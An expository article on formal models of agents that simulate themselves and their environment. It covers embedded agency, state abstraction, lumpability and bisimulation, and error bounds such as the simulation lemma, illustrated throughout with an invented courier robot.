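# Formal models of agents that simulate themselves and their environment

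## What a self-simulating agent is

A self-simulating agent is a system that runs simplified models of its own behaviour and its surroundings before it acts. Most planning programs model only their surroundings. A chess program that looks ahead, for example, models the board but assumes that it will play the best move it can find at every later turn. A self-simulating agent instead predicts the moves it will actually make, including its usual mistakes.

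There is no single agreed formalism for such agents, and existing models draw on several fields. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, supplies the loop of action and observation. The theory of universal agents describes how an agent with unlimited computing power would learn any environment that a program could generate. Computability theory establishes what programs can and cannot work out about programs, including themselves. Causal modelling defines what "what would happen if" means, and computational mechanics provides a way to find the smallest set of states that still predicts a process. Decision theory covers how the agent chooses, which is awkward when the agent can predict its own choice.

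### The loop of action and observation

An agent is anything that receives observations and produces actions. Its environment is whatever receives those actions and returns the observations. At each time step t, the agent produces an action aₜ and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The history hₜ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) is the record of actions and observations through step t.

A policy is the rule that takes a history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Write π(a | h) for the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The environment has a rule of the same shape: μ(o | h, a) is the probability of observation o when the agent takes action a after history h. The two rules take turns, so the probability of a history two steps long is

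π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · μ(o₂ | h₁, a₂)

and longer histories add further pairs of factors. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of agents that predict their own actions, start from this set-up and pair each observation with a reward. Both rules look at the whole history, so the environment may change over time and may contain other agents that are learning.

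To choose among actions the agent needs a score. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, gives a compact version in which every set is finite. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount γ, also between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later utilities. With m(o | h, a) for the agent's estimate of the environment's rule, the value v of a history, and of a history followed by an action, is

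v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ m(o | h, a) · v(hao)

The value of a history is its own utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it. Taking the maximum at each step amounts to predicting that the agent will always choose the best available action, which is wrong for an agent with a fixed habit.

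### A courier robot

The habit can lead to losses, as in this invented example. A courier robot can accept or decline an offer to deliver a parcel. It gains 10 if it completes the delivery, loses 5 if it accepts and then gives up, and gets 0 if it declines. Its battery reading runs from 0 to 100. Whenever the reading is below 20, the robot turns back to charge, even with a parcel on board, and abandoning a job this way counts as giving up.

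The robot has a model of the streets, the traffic and the battery drain. That model alone predicts success with probability 0.9, but with the robot's charging habit the true rate is 0.2.

The model of the streets may contain no mistakes. Its 0.9 can be read as the rate at which a robot that always kept driving would arrive, and 0.2 as the rate at which this robot arrives. A model of streets and traffic leaves out the charging rule, which is part of the robot's own controller. The difference between the two rates is large enough to change whether the job is worth taking.

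### One decision with two models

A self-simulating agent has a self-model as well as an environment model. The environment model, m(o | h, a), predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's action. The self-model, s(a | h), predicts the agent's action from the history, though some self-models predict its performance instead. Meulemans and colleagues define both models as conditional probabilities of a joint model, which generates actions and observations together. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, argue that the environment, self- and joint models are different objects, not one model with different prediction targets. For example, information that is enough to predict what a robot will observe in the streets may be useless for predicting when it will turn round.

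With both models in hand, the courier's decision about an offer goes as follows.

1. It observes. The offer, the robot's position and the battery reading join the history.
2. It abstracts. An abstraction is a simpler system together with a map that takes each detailed state to a state of the simpler one. The city becomes a route with a length and some random delay. The robot itself becomes a battery number and one rule, "below 20, turn back".
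3. It simulates itself and the environment together. The robot sets the first action to "accept". The environment model supplies the next position and battery reading, the self-model supplies the action that the robot would take on seeing them, and the two alternate until the parcel arrives or the robot is back at its charger. If the simulated battery falls to 19 on the way, the self-model returns "turn back" and the run ends in a failed job. Traffic is random, so the robot repeats the run many times. It does the same for "decline", which takes no time at all.
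4. It compares the average payoffs of the two options.
5. It acts.
6. It checks the prediction against what happened. A battery that drained faster than in the simulation points to a fault in the environment model. A detour that the robot made and the simulation lacked points to the self-model.

In step 3, the robot sets the first action to "accept" to see what would follow, and uses its self-model to predict only the later actions. If the self-model also predicted the first action, the simulation would forecast the robot's decision but could not inform it.

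Much of this procedure already exists in agents with one model. Winfield (2014) described a "Consequence Engine" that ran in real time on a small e-puck robot. The program simulated the consequences of each possible next action, evaluated them for the robot and for others nearby, and inhibited the actions with bad results. The definition of "bad" depended on the purpose, so for a safer robot it meant unsafe. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) states a similar routine formally. The agent proposes candidate actions, predicts their consequences through a world model and selects the sequence with the best expected long-term progress. A separate component, the actor, then turns the plan into concrete actions. In the courier's case, the problem would arise at this last step. The plan "drive to the address" can score well in the world model and still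 fail because the actor has its own charging rule.

### Outside the environment and inside it

In the loop, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, and nothing else passes between them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of where this model fails, explains the difficulty through two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei can hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

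Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about all of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can be harmed from inside or outside, and she can also rebuild herself. Her action is itself a fact about the world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

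Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of its environment. These features are related. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, so that it is not obvious which outputs are the agent's own.

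The standard idealised model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot appear in any of the environments it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it.

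Theorists disagree about how to make an agent embedded. A self-model alone is not enough. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy, keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so Meulemans and colleagues still class it as "decoupled", their word for dualistic. Their own agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions and observations together. Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about other agents that resemble it. But each universe is still an alternating sequence of actions and observations, so it keeps the input and output channels that, on Demski and Garrabrant's account, an embedded agent does not have.

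Orseau and Ring went further and, in their most extreme model, treated the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a definition with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. Other proposals are described only in prose. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, for instance, divides the world into the agent, the external world and the dynamics between them, and places a self-model inside the agent's model of the world.

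The courier robot is a mild case. Its battery is part of both the robot and the world the robot has to predict, so one could draw the boundary between agent and environment on either side of the battery.

### The regress

If an embedded agent tried to keep a complete model of its world, the model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model inside the agent. That inner model would have to include another, and so on without end. The courier robot would have this problem if it tried to forecast exactly what will happen on its street in the next hour. The forecast depends on where the robot will drive, which depends on its decision, which depends on the forecast.

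It is not obvious how much this rules out. A description can refer to itself without growing. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, an essay that treats embedded agency as a problem of map-making, suggests a data structure that contains a pointer to itself, and programmers know how to write a program that has access to its own source code. Running the description is harder, because each run of the self-model requires another run inside it, and the computation this takes limits what an agent can learn from the nested runs. This leaves open whether any agent can simulate itself exactly and, if so, which questions about itself it can answer before it has to act.

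### A low-resolution self

The natural proposal is to give up exactness, as people seem to do. Someone who rehearses a difficult conversation imagines roughly what they would say, without simulating their own brain. The courier's single rule is also an inexact self-model, since it leaves out the motors, the wheels and nearly all of the software.

Hibbard proposes a coarse self-model for agents with limited computing resources. An agent may want to know how much better it would do with a faster processor, but its present processor can't compute everything the faster one would and still keep up with the environment. His self-modeling agent therefore looks back over its history and calculates the discounted utility that followed each past action. It adds these values to its observations and fits a single model to the enlarged history, so that the model learns to predict them. The agent then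 takes the next action with the highest predicted value and looks no further ahead, so it represents its own future with only one number per action. Hibbard uses chess to illustrate why this can work. There is an approximate relation between a chess program's search depth and its rating, which lets people predict the strength of an improved program before building it.

A coarse self-model can leave out many details and still be reliable for some questions. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of a street map of New York, which omits potholes, street widths and water mains but still reliably shows distances and which places one can reach. An abstraction is faithful for a stated set of questions if it gives the same answers as the detailed system, exactly or within a stated error. The courier's rule may be faithful for "will the robot finish this job?" but is useless for "how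 fast will it take the corner?". The designer or the agent therefore has to choose the questions before deciding what the self-model can leave out.

A map used for planning must meet requirements that a street map does not. According to *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, the map must support what-if questions, and its what-ifs must correspond to what-ifs in the world. The agent must also recognise which part of the map represents its own computations and actions. For example, the courier has to know that it is the thing in the simulation that turns back at 19.

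An agent's prediction about itself can also change what the agent does. A courier robot that predicts it will turn back might charge before setting out, and the prediction would then be wrong. A prediction that remains correct after the agent has acted on it is called a fixed point, and using a low-resolution model does not guarantee that one exists.

How serious this is depends on whether self-reference is an extra complication or part of the foundations. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* takes the first view. It claims that a sound theory of ordinary maps will supply the rules for maps that contain themselves, and illustrates this claim without trying to prove it. A commenter on the essay is more cautious, because ordinary maps permit tempting simplifications, such as treating every statement as basically true or false, and some of these may fail once the map is part of the territory. The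 commenter accepts that studying ordinary maps alone might still lead to the right notion, but thinks the self-referential case gives more guidance about what to look for.

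## How an abstraction is defined

When a model is not part of the system it describes, mathematicians can state exactly what makes an abstraction work. A function f maps each detailed state to a coarse one. Several detailed states usually share a coarse state, so f sorts the detailed states into blocks. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) defines a state abstraction, also called a state aggregation, as any function of this kind.

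By that definition, even a useless sorting is an abstraction. But an agent can run a simulation on the coarse states only if the present coarse state contains enough information to predict the next one.

### Abstracting before or after a step

In a deterministic system, a rule T takes each detailed state x to the next one. The abstraction works if there is a rule T′ on the coarse states such that

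f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for every detailed state x

There are two routes from a detailed state to a later coarse state. Either the detailed system takes a step and f abstracts the result, or f abstracts first and the coarse system takes the step. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) draws these routes as a rectangle, with time along one side and the level of detail along the other. If both routes always lead to the same coarse state, the diagram "commutes", and the coarse states have a law of motion of their own.

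This can fail for the courier robot's battery. Suppose the battery loses one point per minute of driving until it reaches 0, and ignore charging. Let f label readings below 20 "low" and all others "fine". After a minute of driving, a reading of 50 becomes 49, which is still fine, but a reading of 20 becomes 19, which is low. Since f labels both 50 and 20 "fine", T′(fine) would have to be both fine and low. Dropping the parcel's colour from the state doesn't cause this problem, because the battery drains at the same rate whatever the colour.

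Atay and colleagues describe how such a failure appears at the coarse level. The coarse system can seem random even though the detailed one is not, because an observer who sees only "fine" cannot tell in which minute the label will change. The coarse system can also seem to have a memory, because an observer who counts the minutes since the battery read 100 will see the label change to "low" at minute 81 every time.

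Traffic is random, so the courier also needs a version of the condition for probabilities. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Write P(x, x′) for the probability of moving from x to x′, and P′(A, B) for the coarse system's probability of moving from block A to block B. The condition is now

Σ P(x, x′) = P′(A, B) for every x in A, with the sum over all x′ in B

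and it must hold for every pair of blocks. In other words, the total probability of entering B must be the same from every state in A. A theorem of Kemeny and Snell, which Atay and colleagues restate, makes this condition both necessary and sufficient. As *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) specifies, it holds exactly when the coarse process is a Markov chain for every choice of starting probabilities. The usual names for the property are strong lumpability and ordinary lumpability.

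### Four states reduced to two

Suppose the courier is always in one of four situations: driving on a main road (a), driving on a back street (b), waiting at a light (c) or waiting behind a van (d). The map f sends a and b to "moving", and c and d to "stopped". These invented probabilities describe how the courier's situation changes from one minute to the next.

| From | to a | to b | to c | to d | Total to moving | Total to stopped |
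|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rows for a and b differ in all four columns, but their totals agree, and so do the totals for c and d. The coarse system therefore needs only two numbers, the 0.3 probability that a moving robot stops and the 0.6 probability that a stopped robot starts moving. It also matches the full table on longer forecasts. For example, the probability that a moving robot is moving two minutes later is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67, and the full table gives the same answer starting from either a or b.

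Suppose the probability of going from a to c rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the probability of staying in a falls from 0.5 to 0.3 so that the row still adds up to 1. The condition now fails for the step from moving to stopped, because the total is 0.5 from a but still 0.3 from b, and no single number can represent both. If the robot starts in a, the probability that it keeps moving is 0.50 in the first minute. If it keeps moving, that probability rises to 0.58 in the second minute and 0.62 in the third, since each minute of movement makes it more likely that the robot has reached a back street. Knowing that the robot is moving is therefore no longer enough to predict the next step without a record of how long it has been moving. If the 0.2 taken from staying in a had been added to the probability of going from a to b instead, the totals would not have changed and the abstraction would still work.

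Some abstractions pass a weaker test. *Software in the natural world* (2024) calls a chain weakly lumpable if its coarse process is Markov for at least one choice of starting probabilities. Take three states grouped into the blocks {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}. From *a* the chain always goes to *c*, and from *b* or *c* it goes to *a* or *b* with equal probability. If the chain starts in *c*, an observer who sees only the blocks will see it leave {*a*, *b*} exactly half the time, whatever happened before. But a robot that knows it is in *a* can be certain that *c* comes next, so the coarse forecast of one half is wrong for it. A self-simulating agent needs the strong version because it starts its simulation from whatever state it is in. Crane, Holroyd and Russell (2026), in *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain*, discuss a general form of the three-state example under the name exact lumping,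 and remark that such lumpings tend to be the surprising ones.

An abstraction can satisfy even the strong version without being useful. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) points out that putting every state into one block always satisfies it. The resulting model is correct, but it predicts only that the system will be in some state.

### Homomorphism and bisimulation

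Once an agent can choose among actions, the next state depends on its choice. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(x, a, x′) of moving from x to x′ after action a, and an expected reward R(x, a). An MDP is simpler than the loop of action and observation with its full history, because the present state contains everything in the history that affects what happens next.

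A homomorphism is a map from one system to a simpler one that preserves the dynamics. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, give two conditions for a map between MDPs to be a homomorphism. For every state and action, the total probability of entering each block of states that map to the same coarse state must match the corresponding transition probability in the coarse model, and the reward must match the coarse model's reward. They describe the first condition as the stochastic version of commuting with the dynamics.

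A homomorphism can also rename actions, with different names in different states. In one example, a robot moves on a square grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal in one corner. Going east from cell A and going north from its mirror image B both bring the robot one step closer to the goal. The homomorphism merges A and B into one coarse cell and translates "north at B" into "east". Without renaming, this grid cannot shrink. A policy that is optimal in the coarse model remains optimal when translated back to the detailed one. If several detailed actions share a coarse action, the translated policy splits that action's probability equally among them.

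Bisimulation expresses the requirement as a relation between detailed states and needs no second system. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each block of bisimilar states. Crane and colleagues explain that if f is a strong lumping, then relating the states that f maps to the same coarse state gives a bisimulation.

The definition of bisimilar states refers to itself, so finding them takes an algorithm. The one in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) starts from any sorting of the states into blocks and splits those blocks only as far as the transition condition requires. In the battery example, the starting blocks are "low" (below 20) and "fine" (20 and above). The reading 20 is the only fine reading that drops to low, so it gets its own block. Then 21 is the only fine reading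 that drops to 20, so it gets its own block too, and so on up to 100. The process ends with 81 single-reading blocks and one block for everything below 20. To predict when the robot will turn back, the courier therefore has to keep the battery number, not just whether it is low.

These conditions concern the environment, whereas a self-simulating agent also has to predict its own actions. With a fixed policy π, agent and environment together form a Markov chain whose probabilities are

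P(x, x′) = Σₐ π(a | x) · P(x, a, x′)

This combined chain can violate the condition even when the environment satisfies it for every action. Suppose driving on takes the robot to the next street with probability 0.9 and waiting never does, whatever the parcel's colour, but a bug makes the robot wait whenever the parcel is red. The probability of reaching the next street is then 0.9 with a blue parcel and 0 with a red one. A model of the environment alone can therefore drop the colour, but a simulation that includes the robot has to keep it. This problem does not arise if the policy gives the same action probabilities to all states in a block.

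### What different abstractions preserve

An agent may be able to choose well with a coarser map, without predicting every transition. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the abstractions in the MDP literature into five types by what states in the same block must have in common. Three types use the value of an action, which is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes the action and then follows a given policy.

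In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise what each type of abstraction guarantees. Planning here means solving the coarse model. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the values of actions from experience.

| What states in a block share | Planning on coarse states | Q-learning on coarse states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to blocks, for every action | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
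| Value of every action under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Value of every action under the optimal policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | May not converge, but its values still point to optimal actions |
| Best action only | Can give a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

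Each row makes a weaker demand than the row above it, so an abstraction that satisfies one row also satisfies every row below.

An abstraction can preserve the best action but predict outcomes poorly. For example, a courier at one of two doors can ring or leave. A completed delivery is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. Someone answers the first door with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, so ringing has an expected value of 9 at the first door and 2 at the second, and is the best action at both. An abstraction that merges the doors into one state, "at a door", therefore preserves the best action. But if its coarse model gives the two doors equal weight, it predicts that a delivery will succeed with probability 0.55, which is far off for either door.

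The bad prediction can then cause a mistake in an earlier decision. Suppose the robot is at the depot with a parcel for the second door, and could leave it in a locker for a guaranteed reward of 4. Driving to the door is worth only 2, so the locker is better. But the coarse model assigns "at a door" a value of 5.5, so a planner using it sends the robot to the door.

This case also clears up an apparent conflict in Abel's thesis. A table lists zero value loss for abstractions that keep only the best action, but according to a theorem a page later, they do not always preserve the optimal policy. The loss in the table compares the true optimum with the best policy that can be defined on the coarse states. For the courier, "use the locker at the depot, ring at a door" is such a policy, and it loses nothing. The theorem is about the policy a planner finds by solving the coarse model, which can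 be suboptimal even when a good policy exists on the coarse states.

The abstractions in the middle rows of the table preserve more information, but still not enough for every forecast. A delivery worth 10 that succeeds half the time and a certain delivery worth 5 have the same value, so an abstraction based on values may merge them. The abstraction in the third row has a further weakness for a self-simulating agent, because it assumes that the agent will act optimally from then on. Suppose the courier accepts a ten-minute job that its battery could complete from a reading of either 60 or 25. If it never turned back early, it would earn 10 in both cases, so an abstraction based on optimal values could merge the two readings. But the actual robot turns back after six minutes if it starts at 25, and then loses 5. To predict its own success, the agent needs an abstraction that preserves values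 under the policy it actually follows.

A model can make wrong predictions and still support good choices. Abel's example is a hallway N cells wide and M cells long, with the exit at the far end. If the cells of a single row are merged, the model can no longer predict which cell in the next row the agent will enter when it walks forward, but walking forward is still the right choice. Merging each row into its own state fixes the prediction here, because only the distance to the exit remains, and it reduces the N × M states to M. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that near-optimal performance is sometimes guaranteed even when the coarse process is not Markov. Dropping the Markov requirement allows an agent to merge many more states.

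Coarser abstractions can greatly reduce the number of states. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose state includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Without abstraction, the number of states grows with d². An abstraction that preserves all optimal action values removes the counter but not the colour, because the penalty for the action that changes the colour depends on the colour, so the number of states grows with d. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value removes both, so the number of states no longer depends on d.

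However, an abstraction reduces total computation only if it saves more than it takes to find. An agent cannot merge states by their optimal values until it knows those values, which are usually what it set out to compute. Walsh and colleagues accept this extra computation because they reuse one abstraction across many related tasks. Abel also reports Even-Dar and Mansour's result that finding the abstraction that compresses the most is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases.

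### Wentworth's account

Rewards and optimal actions belong to a particular task, but in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth looks for a definition that covers gases and trees as well as street maps. For instance, the average energy and number of the particles in a gas are enough to predict its pressure. Most of his examples are approximate. A logic gate treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as zero, and noise occasionally makes it give the wrong output. He regards the exact abstractions of mathematics and computer science as a special case.

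Wentworth's later formulation uses distance: an abstraction of something keeps the information about it that is relevant far away. Let X be the detailed state of the thing and Y the state of everything far from it. A summary f(X) is then a good abstraction if

p(Y | X) = p(Y | f(X))

so that someone who has the summary would predict distant events no better with the full details. In a gas, collisions scramble the effects of each molecule's position long before they could reach an instrument across the room, while the effect of the temperature survives the journey.

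Strong lumping has a similar property across time. Crane and colleagues state that once the present coarse state is known, the detailed state adds no information about future coarse states. But lumping requires the coarse state to be enough to predict the next coarse state, as in a simulation, whereas a summary in Wentworth's sense only has to be enough to predict distant things.

Wentworth argues, one problem at a time, that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. With a theory of abstraction, an embedded agent could work out which questions its incomplete world model can still answer, and how to combine models, just as a builder combines a street map with a map of the water mains before digging. An agent that improves itself changes the process that makes its world models, and must find out whether goals it expressed in the old model still make sense in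 the new one. If parts of the agent have goals of their own, the theory must also provide a way to recognise other model-builders in the world. Wentworth allows that some problems don't reduce to abstraction, such as rewriting a program to run faster with the same outputs, but he expects those to be easier.

The greatest obstacle Wentworth sees is a territory that reacts to the map. If a traffic map recommends a quiet route and enough drivers take it, the route is no longer quiet. The commuting condition takes the detailed rule T as given, and the designer has to find an f that fits it. But when the system consults its own map, T depends on f, so changing the map to correct an error also changes what the map has to describe. He suggests that the mapmakers could randomise among several routes, as players do at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

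The commenter who doubted that ordinary maps would be enough was worried about this use of chance. An agent may assign a probability to an outcome because it lacks information, or it may have to treat the outcome as random because it depends on the agent's own belief and would contradict any definite prediction. The commenter suspects that these two cases are fundamentally different. If so, self-reference could change what kind of thing a belief is, and perhaps what an abstraction is.

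Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about, but he was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thinks a missing interpretation of probability would unify the two uses, and he granted that it might involve more than a match between map and territory. As evidence, he offered a puzzle without self-reference. An agent rolls two dice, sees the result, and wants to forget the sum while remembering as much else as possible. In one solution from the discussion, if the dice show 3 and 5, the agent keeps that pair for the sum 8 and picks a random pair for each of the other possible sums. It stores all eleven pairs, each with the probability that its sum had before the roll. The stored belief gives no information about the sum, but the agent still remembers that if the sum was 8, the dice showed 3 and 5.

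The puzzle supports part of the reply, since it shows that discarding information can by itself require an agent to randomise its beliefs. But the commenter's distinction still holds, because drivers, unlike dice, respond to beliefs about them.

The two also disagreed about where to begin. The commenter held that an agent has to find an equilibrium somehow, so the theory should describe how agents learn over time and not only where they end up. Wentworth preferred to start with an agent that takes in information and makes a single decision. He pointed out that people could tell that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew about the evolution that produced them. The commenter replied that researchers had already studied the single-decision case much more than learning, so the easier discoveries were probably in learning, but didn't think Wentworth was wrong to study abstraction in the single-decision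 case.

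## When an abstraction is faithful

The exact conditions for an abstraction rarely hold outside invented examples. Real traffic never matches a table of probabilities perfectly, and an agent that merges two nearly identical streets adds a small error. The agent can still rely on the coarse model if the errors are small enough for its purpose.

How small the model's errors must be depends on the question, how far ahead the agent looks and what it stands to lose. With the courier robot's payoffs, accepting a job that succeeds with probability p has an expected payoff of 10p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/3. Even a large error leaves the decision unchanged when the model predicts 0.9, but when it predicts 0.35, an overestimate of 0.02 is enough to make the robot accept a job with a negative expected payoff.

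### How errors grow

Total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a forecast is within 0.01 of the true distribution in total variation, the probability it gives to any event is within 0.01 of the true probability.

Suppose the coarse model's prediction of the next coarse state is off by at most e in total variation, whatever detailed state the system is in. With e = 0 this is the exact condition for a strong lumping. To see what happens over many steps, imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same start, and pairing their random draws so that the two agree as often as possible. A total variation of e means that they can agree with probability at least 1 − e. So if the two runs have agreed until now, they separate at the next step with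 probability at most e. Adding up these chances over T steps gives

probability of separating within T steps ≤ T · e

Until the two runs separate, any question about what has happened has the same answer in both. The model's error on any question about the first T steps is therefore at most T · e, which is 0.5 when e = 0.01 and T = 50.

The sum is somewhat pessimistic, because runs that have already separated cannot separate again. The runs stay together for T steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ, so the error is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ. For e = 0.01, this bound is 0.395 at 50 steps and 0.634 at 100 steps, where the sum reaches 1 and rules out nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) obtains the same expression by tracking how much the predicted and true distributions overlap.

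The difference between the two bounds can settle a decision. Suppose the model predicts that a 50-step job will succeed with probability 0.8. The simple bound allows a true probability as low as 0.3, which is below the break-even point of 1/3. The sharper bound guarantees at least 0.405, so the robot can safely accept the job.

Actual errors are often much smaller than either bound. In the street example with the altered row, a robot on a main road stops in the next minute with probability 0.5, and a robot on a back street stops with probability 0.3. A coarse model that uses 0.4 for both is off by 0.1 whenever the robot is moving. If the robot starts on the main road, the model's probability that it is moving is wrong by 0.10 after one minute, by 0.01 after two, and by less than 0.03 after that. The simple bound rises to 1 by the tenth minute. The error stays small because the robot's starting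 street matters less as time passes. The bound is larger because it must also hold for systems in which an early error is permanent, such as one where the robot can fall into a canal.

### From probabilities to payoffs

An agent that compares options by their average payoffs needs a bound on value as well as on probability. Kearns and Singh supplied one, the simulation lemma. It compares the value of a policy in the world with the value of the same policy in a model. As Lobel and Parr state the assumptions, the world and the model share their states, actions and discount γ, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every state and policy, the expected reward is off by at most r and the next-state distribution by at most e in total variation. The two values then differ by at most

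r / (1 − γ) + γe / (1 − γ)²

The reward error r can recur at every step, for a discounted total of r / (1 − γ). A transition error sends up to e of the probability to the wrong states, and being in a wrong state can lower the value by as much as 1 / (1 − γ), the highest value any state can have. This loss can also recur at every step, which adds the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ). *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version of the bound for any maximum reward, with a transition term proportional to that maximum.

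Like the simple sum, the lemma counts some errors more than once. Lobel and Parr replace it with

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − r) / (1 − γ(1 − e))

The table shows both bounds for a model with correct rewards (r = 0) and e = 0.01.

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

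A one per cent error hardly matters to an agent that cares mainly about the next ten steps, but it could wipe out most of the value predicted by an agent with a discount factor of 0.999. For the latter agent, the original lemma's bound on the error in value is ten times the largest possible value.

No general bound can be tighter than Lobel and Parr's, because the error equals their bound in one simple case. In the real environment of their example, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it moves with probability e at each step to a state that gives no reward, and stays there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues for improving how models learn because such bounds are already tight, so sharper analysis can add little.

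One option is to make the model most accurate in the states the agent visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the worst error over all states with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This introduces an extra factor of 2. A courier robot that never visits the harbour can then have a poor model of it. But the average is specific to one policy, and a new policy may send the robot to the harbour.

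These bounds apply to the value of a given policy. An agent that searches its model for the best policy can lose twice as much. As Lobel and Parr show, the model's estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by the full bound.

Abel derives similar bounds for merging states that are only roughly alike. Suppose rewards are again up to 1, and an agent merges states only if the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε. The action values in the coarse model are then within ε / (1 − γ) of the true ones. Choosing the action with the highest value in the coarse model can therefore lose up to 2ε / (1 − γ) in one decision, and at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² if the agent does this at every step. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. In Abel's experiments, a larger ε gave fewer states and a greater loss, at a rate that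 varied by task.

An agent can also merge states with similar rewards and transitions. Abel's tolerance here applies separately to the probability of entering each coarse state. Errors can add up across coarse states, so the bound includes the number of coarse states minus one. Allowing an error of 0.01 for each of 1,000 coarse states is a much weaker requirement than limiting total variation to 0.01.

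### What if I did this instead?

The simulation lemma requires the model to be accurate for every policy, including policies the agent has never followed. The agent's past experience cannot establish this accuracy, because a model can match everything the agent has seen and still mispredict the results of other policies.

Suppose the courier robot has a warning lamp that lights whenever the battery is below 20. In one model, the lamp makes the robot turn back. In another, the low battery both lights the lamp and makes the robot turn back. The two models give identical forecasts for every ordinary trip. But when the robot considers switching off the lamp to finish a job, the lamp model predicts a delivery, while the battery model predicts that the robot will still turn back.

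A causal model makes this difference explicit. It consists of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and outside influences. An intervention replaces a chosen variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Switching off the lamp is an intervention. It differs from looking up past trips on which the lamp was off, because on those trips the battery was nearly always fuller.

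Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use interventions to define when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. Let f map detailed states to coarse ones, and let ω map each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the coarse one. Write P[i] for the distribution over detailed states after intervention i, and P′[j] for the distribution over coarse states after intervention j. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

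f(P[i]) = P′[ω(i)] for every allowed intervention i

where f(P[i]) is the distribution over coarse states that results from applying f. Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. This is the commuting condition again, with an intervention in place of a step of time.

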